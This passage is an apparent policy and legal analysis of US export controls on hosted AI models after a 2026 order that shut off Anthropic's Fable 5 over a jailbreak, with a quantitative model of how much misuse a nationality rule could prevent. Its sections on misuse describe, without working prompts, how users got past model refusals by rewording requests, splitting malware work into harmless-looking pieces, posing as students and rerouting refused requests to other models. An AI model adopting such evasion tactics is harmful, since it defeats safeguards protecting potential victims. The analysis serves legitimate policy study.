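The EAR don't cover published software and information, and the Harvard Law Review essay suggests that this exclusion could apply to Fable 5 because it was so widely available. Anthropic could have used this as a fallback if the claim that users never receive the model failed. It could have argued that, if giving people access does release the model, the company released it to the whole public on 9 June. This argument would be harder to make for Mythos 5, which only a small group of partners could use.

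### If the export is each answer

The remaining possibility is that running the model for a foreigner is not itself an export, but Anthropic exports technology whenever an answer contains it. A user plainly receives the answer, so the difficulty over "release" disappears. Rozenshtein thinks the EAR's definition of technology arguably covers outputs that someone needs to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law clearly applies to outputs, because the definitions depend on what the information is for, not on whether a person or a machine produced it.

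The article draws on tests by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with an expert on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's separate rules for defence items. The institute asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of defence article. Every model produced information that the ITAR would likely control in at least one category. The testers used plain questions and no jailbreaks. They didn't build anything to check the answers, so the tests don't show that the information would work.

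On this theory, the exporter is most likely the company that developed and deployed the model, since it decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government doesn't have to prove fault. If a user in Moscow tricks a model into revealing controlled missile data, the developer may still be liable. The exclusion for published information wouldn't always protect the developer, because a model can combine scattered public facts into something nobody has published, and answering one user doesn't make the information public.

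Of the three candidates, this one best matches the harm from jailbreaks, because the legal test would at least roughly follow how dangerous the answer is. The output in Amazon's report was corrected code and scripts to test the corrections. Commerce would struggle to show that a script for crashing an outdated program is information required for a controlled cyberweapon. It would have a much stronger case if the output were a complete, working attack on unpatched software in a power station.

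For the same reason, it doesn't support what Lutnick did. He required a licence for the models themselves without naming any kind of output or any controlled item that the outputs would help someone build. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that answers nobody has yet asked for are only potentially accessible, and BIS has said that potential access isn't release. Rozenshtein argues that to justify cutting off all foreign users in advance, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block the controlled answers, a point on which the company and the government disagreed.

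Deciding whether a piece of information is controlled can take an expert hours, and the answer depends on who will receive it. According to Just Security, a company might need no licence to send some information to a Canadian in Canada but be completely prohibited from sending the same information to a Russian in Russia. A provider would have to make this judgement in seconds for people whose nationality and location it can't reliably check.

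If a provider could build a classifier that reliably recognised controlled answers, it could block them for everybody. Checking nationality would then add little beyond letting some Americans have them. Trusted access would select those people more precisely, since most Americans have no need for a working attack on a power station. The threat of liability for each answer may therefore reduce misuse more by pushing developers to repair jailbreaks than by keeping foreigners out, though it is hard to say how much it would add to the pressure developers already face.

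### The lawsuit and the argument from free speech

One Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, did sue the government. The San Jose, California, company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Its software ran on Anthropic's models, and its development team included Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). On 23 June it filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington, DC. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement during the case. Anthropic was not a party.

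Legion claimed that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the Administrative Procedure Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Administrative Procedure Act sets general standards for how federal agencies make decisions, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most actions taken under it from review against those standards. Legion's better argument was probably that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the export statute, and the dispute about "release" would have been central to that argument.

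IEEPA, the basis for most American economic sanctions, includes the Berman Amendment, which stops the President from using the statute to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its outputs are informational materials too, which has some appeal because the model produces text. But the amendment limits only IEEPA, and Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such clause. Even under IEEPA, the exception covers only material that already exists, and a model writes its answer after the user asks for it.

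The First Amendment, which protects free speech and access to information, underlies both the Berman Amendment and the EAR's exclusion for published information. A claim brought directly under the First Amendment wouldn't depend on which statute the government used. Litigants had some success with such claims against encryption controls in the 1990s, when the disputed item was code written by a person. It is less clear whose speech a model's answer is, because the developer didn't write it and the user only asked for it. A user might instead claim a right to receive information, but a court would have to weigh that against the government's security reasons, which are still largely secret.

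Officials could have tried to avoid the problem over "release" by using IEEPA directly. The Treasury Department's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services, so a ban on serving hosted models to Russian customers might be easier to defend as a sanction than as an export control. But the Berman Amendment would then apply directly, and Treasury has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter. The Harvard Law Review essay also considers a 2019 executive order on threats to American information technology, and finds that it was designed for imports and foreign adversaries. None of these powers offered a quick way to block access for all foreigners.

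The court never ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning".

Legion sued eleven days after the order, and Lutnick withdrew the last controls a week later. A future order could easily also end before a judge rules on the merits, especially if the developer would rather negotiate than sue. A control can therefore work in the short run even if its legal basis is weak. Relying on one for months would be riskier, because a customer or developer would have time to win an injunction.

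### What Congress has tried to change

In January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would fill much of the gap by bringing remote access within the export control system. According to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, the bill defines remote access to include a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection such as the internet. Commerce could then require a licence for that access even if the foreign person never received a copy of the item.

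The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee and has not become law. Policy Soup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it with the committee in August.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass it. That argument is reasonable but not decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, and a vote by one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

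If the bill became law, the government would no longer need to interpret "release" broadly enough to cover a prompt and a reply. It would still have to show that the model is an item subject to its control. The bill concerns access by foreign persons, so it would not restrict an American using the same jailbreak.

### The November 2026 rule

The rule that BIS brought into force on 19 November 2026 regulates remote access more indirectly, through a licence requirement on the data centre's chips in a new § 744.24. Declaring instead that renting computing power to a Chinese company is an export of computing power would have contradicted BIS's 2009 opinion. The supplier needs a licence only if it knows that the data centre will serve firms from China or another arms-embargoed country on a significant scale. Firms based in Macau also count, as do firms whose ultimate parent company is in one of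 these places.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. That is about 760 Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip from 2022. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting work between linked data centres, because BIS adds them together. Data centres that provided this much computing power to such firms before the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

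This approach has a firmer legal basis than the June letter, because chips are clearly items and someone has to ship them. Wiley concludes that the rule significantly narrows, but does not entirely overturn, the old position on cloud computing. BIS's choice of this approach also suggests that it prefers not to base a lasting public rule on the claim that remote use is itself an export, though officials may have had other reasons.

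The rule doesn't appear to control access to AI models. Morrison Foerster's list of its changes includes no such control, and BIS said its purpose was to address remote access to chips and servers. The rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091, an unenforced control on model weights. Weights no longer have their own entry on the public list, though BIS could still send a developer an is-informed letter about them.

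The rule might apply to hosted models in one case. When a Chinese company sends prompts to a hosted model, chips in a data centre do work for that company, so a very heavy user might conceivably count as receiving significant computing power. Even on this broad reading, the rule would not help against jailbreaks, because a person looking for flaws in software through one ordinary account uses a tiny fraction of 760 chips.

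BIS could write a public rule for models themselves. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify which technical abilities are of concern across all developers' models and list them under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items that don't yet have a permanent entry. Developers would then know in advance which models need a licence. Kessler told the House in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. He also warned that BIS could restrict the models of developers who don't take part in the voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release.

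## How much misuse a nationality rule can reach

Nobody appears to have measured how much harm from jailbreaks a nationality rule would prevent. A simple calculation shows which facts matter most, and AI companies' threat reports give some evidence about who misuses their models.

### The sum

The five links that a nationality rule depends on reduce to four numbers, because the harm is the same whether a foreign person gets in through a weak check or a borrowed account:

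*R* = *f* × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *s*) × *t*

*R* is the share of a jailbreak's expected harm that the rule prevents. The other letters mean:

- *f*: the share of the harm that comes from people the rule covers
- *c*: the share of that harm whose authors evade the rule
- *s*: the share of the remainder that people could do with help from elsewhere
- *t*: the share of the jailbreak's working life that is left when the rule starts

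To take invented values, let *f* be 0.7, *c* 0.5, *s* 0.6 and *t* 0.8. Out of every 100 units of harm, foreign persons would cause 70. Half of that comes from people who get round the rule, which leaves 35. Sixty per cent of the 35 needs only help that is available elsewhere, which leaves 14. The rule starts after a fifth of the jailbreak's working life has passed, so it prevents about 11 of the original 100 units.

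If the jailbroken model had almost no rivals and *s* were 0.1, the rule would prevent about 25%. With perfect identity checks and *s* still at 0.6, it would prevent only 22%. So with these numbers, a lack of rivals matters slightly more than perfect checks.

### Why separate estimates flatter the rule

The formula works if each factor applies to the harm that remains after the previous factors. In practice, people are likely to estimate the factors separately and multiply them. The result will usually be too high, because the most capable attackers do a lot of the harm and are also the most likely to evade the rule. The people the rule stops are mostly amateurs, who tend to want simpler things that other models can also provide.

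Suppose the 70 units of foreign harm come from a few skilled groups and a much larger number of amateurs (these figures are invented too):

| | Skilled groups | Amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| Harm they would do | 56 | 14 |
| Share that evades the rule | 90% | 10% |
| Share they could do with other help | 20% | 80% |
| Harm the rule can stop | 4.5 | 2.5 |

That makes 7 units, and with *t* at 0.8 the rule prevents 5.6% of the total. Using the averages for all foreign harm, with *c* at 0.74 and *s* at 0.32, would give about 10%, nearly twice the right answer. Counting people instead of harm would increase the error further, because with nine amateurs for every skilled attacker, only 18% of the people would evade.

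Most of the benefit in this example comes from the few skilled attackers who fail to get access. If the evasion rate among skilled attackers fell from 90% to 80%, *R* would rise from 5.6% to 9.2%. Stopping every amateur would raise *R* by much less.

### Who misuses AI models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the fullest recent account of misuse, describes operations that the company broke up between December 2025 and August 2026.

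| Kind of misuse | Where Anthropic places the people behind it |
|---|---|
| Cyber operations | A Russian espionage group, a Chinese-speaking group probably in Changsha, Russian-speaking and French-speaking criminals, a French-speaking activist |
| Influence operations (nine cases) | Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe |
| Surveillance | Mostly China and Iran, also Mali and a commercial vendor that appears to be Israeli-Singaporean |
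| Conventional weapons (six cases) | China three, Russia two, Yemen one |
| Biology (five cases) | Countries withheld, but all in regions the company doesn't serve |
| Fraud | An app studio in China |
| Copying the model by distillation | Seven laboratories in China |

Anthropic attributes none of these cases to anyone in the United States, but it doesn't locate everyone involved, and a French speaker could be a citizen of many countries. Some of the cases are serious. The Russian group, which Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe, and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. The Changsha group, which included two undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organisations and found previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

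Other companies describe a similar mix. At least five of the seven case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) probably began abroad, with two in Cambodia, two in China and one in Russia. The Cambodian cases were scams, one of which used a fake dating agency to draw in young Indonesian men. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. Google found that government-backed groups from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia used AI in late 2025 to do technical research, choose targets and write deceptive emails. According to Anthropic, Microsoft's threat researchers reported in July 2026 on the Russian group's method of attacking hotel guests through the WiFi, which adds some independent support for that case.

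These reports are a poor sample of misuse. Based on them alone, *f* would be close to 1, but most of the bias probably raises that estimate.

The companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel and "aren't typical misuse". A Russian spy ring is therefore more likely to be included than an American trying to break into his ex-wife's email. An American company that wants good relations with Washington also has some reason to write about China and Russia. It may also leave out domestic cases that the police are still investigating.

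Detection is also uneven. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds cases through its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. Someone in a blocked country has to disguise their location, and the disguise can give them away. An American who uses a home connection and their own credit card looks like any other customer. Intelligence partners probably also pass on more about foreign states than about domestic criminals.

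One bias could instead make *f* too low for misuse of AI in general. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may use open-source models or other providers to avoid its monitoring. The best foreign intelligence services may therefore be missing from the reports. But people who have gone to another model do little to support the case for access controls.

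Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques, anonymised them, and sorted them by technique and risk. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they say better detection may explain some of the rise. The data show a lot about what attackers do but little about where they come from. Anthropic could presumably publish a rough breakdown by country, which would be better evidence on *f* than more case studies.

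Even that would often show a location or a language rather than a nationality. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes fraudulent job applications that resembled known North Korean schemes. The company could not determine the locations or nationalities of the people involved, and thought some of the contractors who ran equipment for them may have been in the United States. The security blogger Paganini quotes the company's tally for the same report, in which four of the ten cases probably began in China and others came from places such as Cambodia and apparently the Philippines.

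A high *f* is also weak evidence that nationality predicts misuse. About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States, so foreigners would do most of the harm even if nationality had nothing to do with misuse. A rule that shut out everyone born on a weekday would also have a high *f*, because most people are born on weekdays.

A reasonable guess is that *f* is above 0.9 for state espionage and weapons programmes, and perhaps 0.7 to 0.9 for organised fraud and cybercrime. For stalkers, lone attackers and other individuals who act near where they live, *f* depends on where the victims are, and could easily be below 0.5 if the victims are Americans. The 0.7 in the worked example is a fair middle value, but the evidence is not enough to establish a precise figure.

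### How much of this a new rule would add

Anthropic already refuses service to users in China, Russia and Iran, and OpenAI refuses it to users in China. So many of the most serious cases involve people who gained access despite a location rule that already barred them. These cases raise both *f* and *c* in the formula.

A nationality rule would newly cover foreigners in countries that the companies serve. Anthropic's report suggests that these include some prolific operators, but not often the most dangerous ones. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, most of which drew little visible engagement. In Kenya, a single user produced political posts in batches of 50, and Anthropic found no sign that they reached real people. The French-speaking activist did much more damage, getting inside at least 14 political and related organisations. But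 the activist ran the campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's paid account, so a nationality check would have applied to the keys' owners rather than to the activist.

The rule could still reduce harm from the countries already blocked if it came with stricter checks than the location blocks use. That benefit would come from the checks, which a provider could introduce without shutting out Canadians.

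### Misuse that needed a jailbreak

Most threat reports cover all kinds of misuse, but *R* includes only harm that a jailbreak makes possible. A lot of misuse needs no jailbreak because each request looks harmless.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, whose users asked for short comments and cartoons about electricity prices and tariffs. The models will produce these for anyone. The app studio in Anthropic's fraud case used Claude to play more than 4,700 fictional people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Its instructions looked like those for a normal role-playing game, and the fraud could not be detected from any single conversation. A buyer in Moscow had Claude draft price enquiries and tender documents to get round European trade controls, and each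 of those requests also looked ordinary.

The biology cases are more worrying, but by Anthropic's account none depended on a successful jailbreak. In one, the classifier blocked every exchange about a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible, and the platform's developer arranged to send refused requests to a competitor's model. In another, a bird-flu researcher could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models. The remaining three involved a poxvirus grant and research on venoms and toxins. The classifiers let nearly all of this work through because it also has medical uses and they weren't designed to stop it.

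Other people did get around refusals. A user linked to the Chinese police asked for a weekly report on potential troublemakers, and Claude refused. After the user reworded the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens to target for "control". Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, who had more success after splitting the work into small, harmless-looking pieces. A weapons team in northern Yemen also split its work across sessions and hid what the software was for. Claude blocked many of the team's requests but still helped with guidance software for a rocket, whose test flight apparently failed.

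Other reports describe similar tricks. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports that Russian-language users asked for pieces of malware step by step after OpenAI's models blocked direct requests. Some state-backed users of Google's Gemini pretended to be students in hacking competitions, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*.

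These count as jailbreaks, but they are mostly improvised, and the users adapted them to one task at a time. They don't much resemble a single phrase that a government hears about and responds to the next day.

None of the companies reports what share of misuse depended on a jailbreak, so it is unknown whether *f* is higher or lower for that misuse. People who persist after a refusal may be more likely to work for a state, but they may just as well be bored hobbyists, most of whom do no harm and never appear in a report.

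There is almost no published evidence of misuse of Fable 5. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on any Fable or Mythos model up to August. The one relevant case was an attempt by the Chinese developer Zhipu to copy Fable's cyber abilities through distillation. Zhipu gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results, then switched to an older Claude model and a model from a rival American company. Anthropic may have missed something, and Fable had been on sale for only about two months. But if Anthropic is right, a nationality rule could have prevented very little harm of this kind.

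The rule would also shut out scammers and propagandists who never needed a jailbreak, unless they evaded it. But they would misuse the models whether or not the jailbreak existed, so this is an argument for a permanent rule rather than an emergency order.

### How jailbreaks spread, and how much time is left

The value of *t* depends heavily on who finds the jailbreak and whom they tell.

Some people who find jailbreaks report them privately, as Amazon's researchers did. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that outsiders could also submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. When someone reports a jailbreak only to the provider, there may be no misuse to prevent unless someone else discovers the same technique.

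Attackers also search for techniques that work, sometimes systematically. One AI laboratory that wanted to copy Claude's step-by-step reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract it. The great majority failed, and the laboratory built a larger campaign on the ones that worked. Other attackers buy jailbreaks. *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI* (Paganini, 2026) mentions underground "jailbreak" services, and Google says the underground market for illicit AI tools matured during 2025.

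Finally, people post jailbreaks in public. A public post gives the technique to the most misusers, but the provider can also read it and start on a fix the same day.

Two invented timelines show how this affects *t*. If someone posts a jailbreak, the government acts on day 3 and the provider fixes the jailbreak on day 10, *t* is 0.7. Suppose instead that a hostile group secretly uses a jailbreak for 100 days before anyone notices. If the government acts one day after the discovery and the provider fixes the jailbreak 19 days later, *t* is only about 0.16. The government is slowest to act on jailbreaks that attackers keep secret, and these may well do the most harm.

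The June order did well on this factor. When the shutdown came, about 18 of the 21 days between Fable 5's launch and the repair were left, so *t* was roughly 0.86. It was that high partly because the repair was slow. If Anthropic had finished the repair a week after launch, *t* would have been a little over a half.

These figures assume that harm builds up evenly over the jailbreak's life. If the technique is spreading, more of the harm comes late, and an early order prevents more of it than *t* suggests. If skilled attackers have it from the start, much of the harm comes early. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals went from a single stolen access code to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An attacker who has already found a software flaw with a model's help also still knows about it after the account is closed.

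An order can also help spread the jailbreak. People learned from news of the June order that Fable 5 had a weakness worth looking for. This publicity hardly mattered then, because the model was offline for everybody, but it could matter much more under a working nationality rule.

A permanent rule would have a *t* of 1 even for unreported jailbreaks, because it would be in force before anyone found them. It would also be in force when no jailbreak was a concern.

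### If the feared user is a foreign intelligence service

The case for a nationality rule is much stronger if the aim is to keep a model from foreign military intelligence, the risk Lutnick named in the June letter. Almost everyone who works for such a service is a foreign person, so *f* is close to 1 for the harm the service would do. Anthropic's weapons cases show that the worry is realistic. A researcher with links to Chinese military institutions used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, and partway through the project changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

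Substitution may also be less of a problem here, because a service with good hackers of its own gains little from a mediocre model but could gain a lot from the best one. Some evidence suggests that attackers care about the difference. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, all of which failed, and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. This is encouraging for access controls in general, but that model was closed to almost everyone, while a nationality rule leaves a model open to every American customer.

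The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* adds that Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous for general release without its safeguards. It argues that if people could easily jailbreak those safeguards, Fable 5 might pose the kind of foreseeable risk that leads governments to regulate other technologies. That conditional claim seems right, but the June jailbreak probably did not unlock the dangerous abilities.

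With *f* at 1, *s* at 0.1 and *t* at 0.8, the rule prevents 36% of the harm if half of it comes from people who evade the rule, and 7% if nine tenths does. The higher evasion rate is more plausible for an intelligence service, but preventing 7% of the harm could still be worthwhile. If a jailbreak carried a 1% chance of an attack that cost $100 billion, the expected harm would be $1 billion and the rule would prevent $70 million of it, before accounting for the burden the rule places on everyone else.

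The rule might also delay people it can't keep out. After Anthropic banned the platform that served the chikungunya researchers, its operator was back within days. If returning takes five days and fixing the jailbreak takes 18, the operator loses more than a quarter of the time in which the jailbreak works. The formula leaves out this delay because it assumes the rule has no effect on anyone who evades it.

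However, the most serious harm can also come from criminal groups. Google describes one that planned a mass attack on vulnerable systems, which the company thinks it may have prevented. The rule wouldn't cover any American members of such a group. The delay helps only against people who start looking for access after the order, so an intelligence service that had already opened a few accounts in American names would lose no time.

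## Deemed-export enforcement in companies and universities

American employers have screened people by nationality under the deemed-export rule for decades. Unlike the provider of a hosted model, they have met the person and seen their identity documents, and they can monitor which files the person opens. If many people still get access to technology that the rule bars them from, a nationality rule for a model's customers is unlikely to do better.

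### One engineer's licence

Suppose a laboratory that designs parts for military aircraft hires an engineer who is an Indian citizen on an H-1B work visa. Before showing her a drawing, the laboratory has to find out whether it needs a licence to do so. According to *Export Controls* (2011), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, the employer checks whether the technology is on the control list, whether sending it to India would need a licence, and whether any exception applies.

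Classifying the technology can be the slowest part. This laboratory's work is easier to classify because technology for military aircraft has its own entry on the list, 9E610. A laboratory that can't classify its work can ask BIS for an official answer, but BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* gives an average wait of 201 days, compared with 38 days for a licence.

The laboratory then confirms that India is her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Since 2011, employers have also had to certify on the visa petition whether they need an export licence for the job.

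The application describes the technology and what she will do with it, and includes her résumé, visa type and list of publications. BIS may refer it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Those departments have 30 days to make a recommendation, and disagreements go to an interagency committee, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

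Licence applications of all types took an average of 62 days in 2025, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. If the laboratory applies on her first day, 1 March, and her application takes that long, she can see the drawings on 2 May. Until then, her colleagues have to keep her out of the shared folders and design reviews, and avoid discussing the drawings where she can hear. The licence will almost certainly carry security conditions. The laboratory will typically need a written plan for who may open which files and enter which rooms, and it must keep its export records for five years.

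The companies that CSIS surveyed reported waiting much longer than the official average, though most of them deal in semiconductors, where reviews are harder. In a July 2026 letter to BIS, members of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cited reports that officials were holding routine applications indefinitely, despite a statutory limit of 90 days. They also noted that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff. BIS reports processing about 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than in fiscal 2023.

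### Why BIS rarely refuses

The engineer will very probably get her licence. BIS's *Analysis of U.S. Trade with India, 2022* records 112 deemed-export applications for Indian nationals that year. BIS approved 102, returned nine without a decision and denied one, its only denial for an Indian national in five years. BIS reports that it also approved 24 of the 25 applications for British nationals. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022) reports that even for Chinese nationals, BIS denied only three of 482 applications in 2020.

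Nationality determines whose case BIS reviews, and BIS then nearly always grants the licence, based on the person's record and the employer's precautions. The requirement may still have some effect, because employers presumably don't apply for people they expect BIS to refuse, and the conditions on a licence may prevent some leaks. A rule that shut out every foreign person because of a jailbreak would also select people by nationality, but it would refuse them all, regardless of their record or their employer's precautions.

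BIS also receives few applications for deemed exports. In 2022 it received 1,457, including those for releases to third-country nationals abroad, which was less than 4% of its caseload. Its latest annual report gives no separate figure for deemed exports.

### What the auditors found

GAO first reviewed the deemed-export system in 2002. It found that Commerce had no programme to check whether employers obeyed the conditions on their licences, and recommended one. Commerce set one up in fiscal 2006 but dropped it after fiscal 2007, citing other priorities and a tight budget. When GAO reviewed the system again in 2011, Commerce still had no one assigned to visit workplaces and check whether foreign employees could open files their licences didn't cover.

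Commerce had also cut back its search for employers who never applied. In fiscal 2001, its analysts screened about 54,000 visa applications from overseas and referred about 160 to field offices. In fiscal 2009, they screened 150 and referred one. Officials told GAO that following leads and intelligence produced better investigations, but provided no documents to support this. Their argument has some merit, since the mass screening had produced one referral for about every 340 applications. But one referral in a year is very little for a country that employs so many foreign engineers.

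GAO tried to estimate how many licences might be missing. Between fiscal 2004 and 2009, the government approved about 1.05 million H-1B visas in high-technology fields for people from 13 countries of concern. Deemed-export licences covered about 3,200 people from those countries over the same period, or one person for every 330 visas. Most programmers and biologists never work with controlled technology, so this ratio isn't a rate of violations. GAO criticised Commerce for not trying to find out how many of the visa recipients did work with it.

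Thirteen years later, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about newer controls. The auditors sampled 76 approved licences for exports to China and found that officials had followed the rules in every case. They were much less satisfied with safeguards inside American companies, where BIS relies partly on the companies themselves to track which foreign employees can see controlled chip technology. Senior officials admitted that BIS has no programme to assess whether the tracking works.

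The officials argued in their defence that companies have their own reasons to be careful, since a leak could ruin them. This argument has considerable merit. A chip designer's secrets are worth as much to its competitors as to a foreign army, so it would guard them even without an export law.

### Penalties, and who reports the violations

Between fiscal 2004 and 2009, 16 deemed-export investigations ended in penalties. Commerce fined 14 companies about $2.3 million in total, an average of roughly $164,000 each. The largest fine, $560,000, was for releasing technical data to a foreign national without permission. In the criminal cases, Commerce imposed fines of $517,000 and barred one company and two individuals from exporting for 20 years each. Nine of the 16 cases, including all three criminal ones, involved nationals of the same country. GAO doesn't name that country or the companies.

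These penalties are far smaller than those for shipping goods. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment to a company on its restricted list, more than a hundred times the six-year total for deemed exports. BIS took 53 administrative actions in fiscal 2025 and describes none of them as a deemed-export case in its summaries. Most involved aircraft, guns or electronic parts. Some deemed-export cases may have ended in warning letters, but BIS doesn't itemise the 455 it sent that year.

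BIS doesn't appear to publish how many deemed-export violations it learns about from the companies themselves, but there are good reasons to think the share is high. A shipment of electronics passes through customs and leaves a record, whereas a conversation between two engineers leaves nothing for an inspector to find. BIS also presses companies to disclose violations. In fiscal 2023 it announced that deliberately not disclosing a significant possible violation would count against a company when it set the penalty, and it offered stronger incentives to report violations by others. BIS would have less need for these policies if it could detect violations well on its own, but it encourages disclosure for every kind of export, so this is only weak evidence about deemed exports.

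The low number of penalties could therefore mean that most employers comply, or that most violations stay hidden. GAO leaned towards the second explanation, citing intelligence officials who said that some countries send engineers and students to collect technology, but the evidence doesn't settle the question. Either way, the system depends on employers knowing that they have broken the rule. A provider whose customer lied about being American would not know that it had a violation to report.

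### University research

Much of this doesn't apply to universities because the EAR generally don't cover information that arises from fundamental research, which broadly means research whose results the scientists intend to publish and share freely. A Chinese doctoral student can help discover a new alloy at an American university without a licence. But the exemption doesn't cover all the information used to produce those results. If a company lends the research group its controlled furnace designs, the student may need a licence to read them.

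Even the government finds the boundary confusing. Following Commerce's advice about technology for using controlled equipment, the National Institutes of Health, the main federal agency for medical research, once applied for 37 deemed-export licences. Commerce spent 17 months processing them, then told the agency it didn't need to apply for such licences, although the regulation had not changed.

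A university group that discovers a jailbreak and plans to publish it would have a good claim to the exemption for its findings. If the law treated access to the model as an export, the exemption wouldn't necessarily entitle the group's foreign members to use the model. Model weights and unpublished safety methods at a company such as Anthropic have a weaker claim to the exemption, because the company doesn't intend to publish them.

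### Checking nationality without discriminating

The Immigration and Nationality Act generally bars employers from hiring only American citizens for sensitive work to avoid deemed exports. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents from discrimination over citizenship status in hiring and firing. Those people aren't foreign persons under the EAR, so an employer can't cite the need for a licence as a reason to reject them.

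In April 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties after the Justice Department found that it had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. The company had also merged its export-compliance check with its check on permission to work. In guidance issued that month, the department told employers to keep the two checks separate and explained that export law neither requires nor allows them to limit jobs to citizens.

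The two laws conflict less than employers sometimes fear, because they draw the line between insiders and outsiders in nearly the same place. In practice, the difficulty is asking enough questions to identify foreign persons without demanding extra documents from people who turn out not to be foreign persons. A company with a human resources department and a few months can manage this, but mistakes would be much more likely if it had to act on a Friday evening, after a letter from the Commerce Secretary threatening criminal penalties.

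The Act's ban on citizenship discrimination concerns employment, so it wouldn't stop a provider from asking customers for passports, though other civil-rights laws might.

### The AI laboratories

The June order applied to Anthropic's foreign staff as well as its customers. None of the leading AI companies appears to publish how many of its researchers are foreign persons, but the number is probably large. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), by the think tank MacroPolo, estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. These figures are a poor measure of how many company researchers are foreign persons, because they include universities and because many people who studied abroad have since acquired green cards or American citizenship.

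Earlier officials had tried to avoid requiring deemed-export licences for such staff. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, told Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration "generally exempted most of the emerging tech controls from deemed export controls" because it worried about the effect on American business. The inspector general's report confirms this for the most important case, the October 2022 controls on advanced chips. Under those controls, companies needed no licence to show the technology to Chinese nationals working in the United States. BIS officials had concluded that the talent's value to national security outweighed the risk of a leak. They kept the exemption after a public consultation in which companies warned that ending it would force them to remove experienced employees.

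In June 2026, by contrast, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic needed a licence to use Fable 5. Officials from several departments had weighed the benefits of employing foreign staff against the risk of espionage before granting the 2022 exemption, whereas Lutnick's letter came about a day after Jassy raised the jailbreak with Bessent. A defender of the 2026 order could still argue that the exemption was a mistake, since the inspector general thought it created a risk that BIS had done too little to manage.

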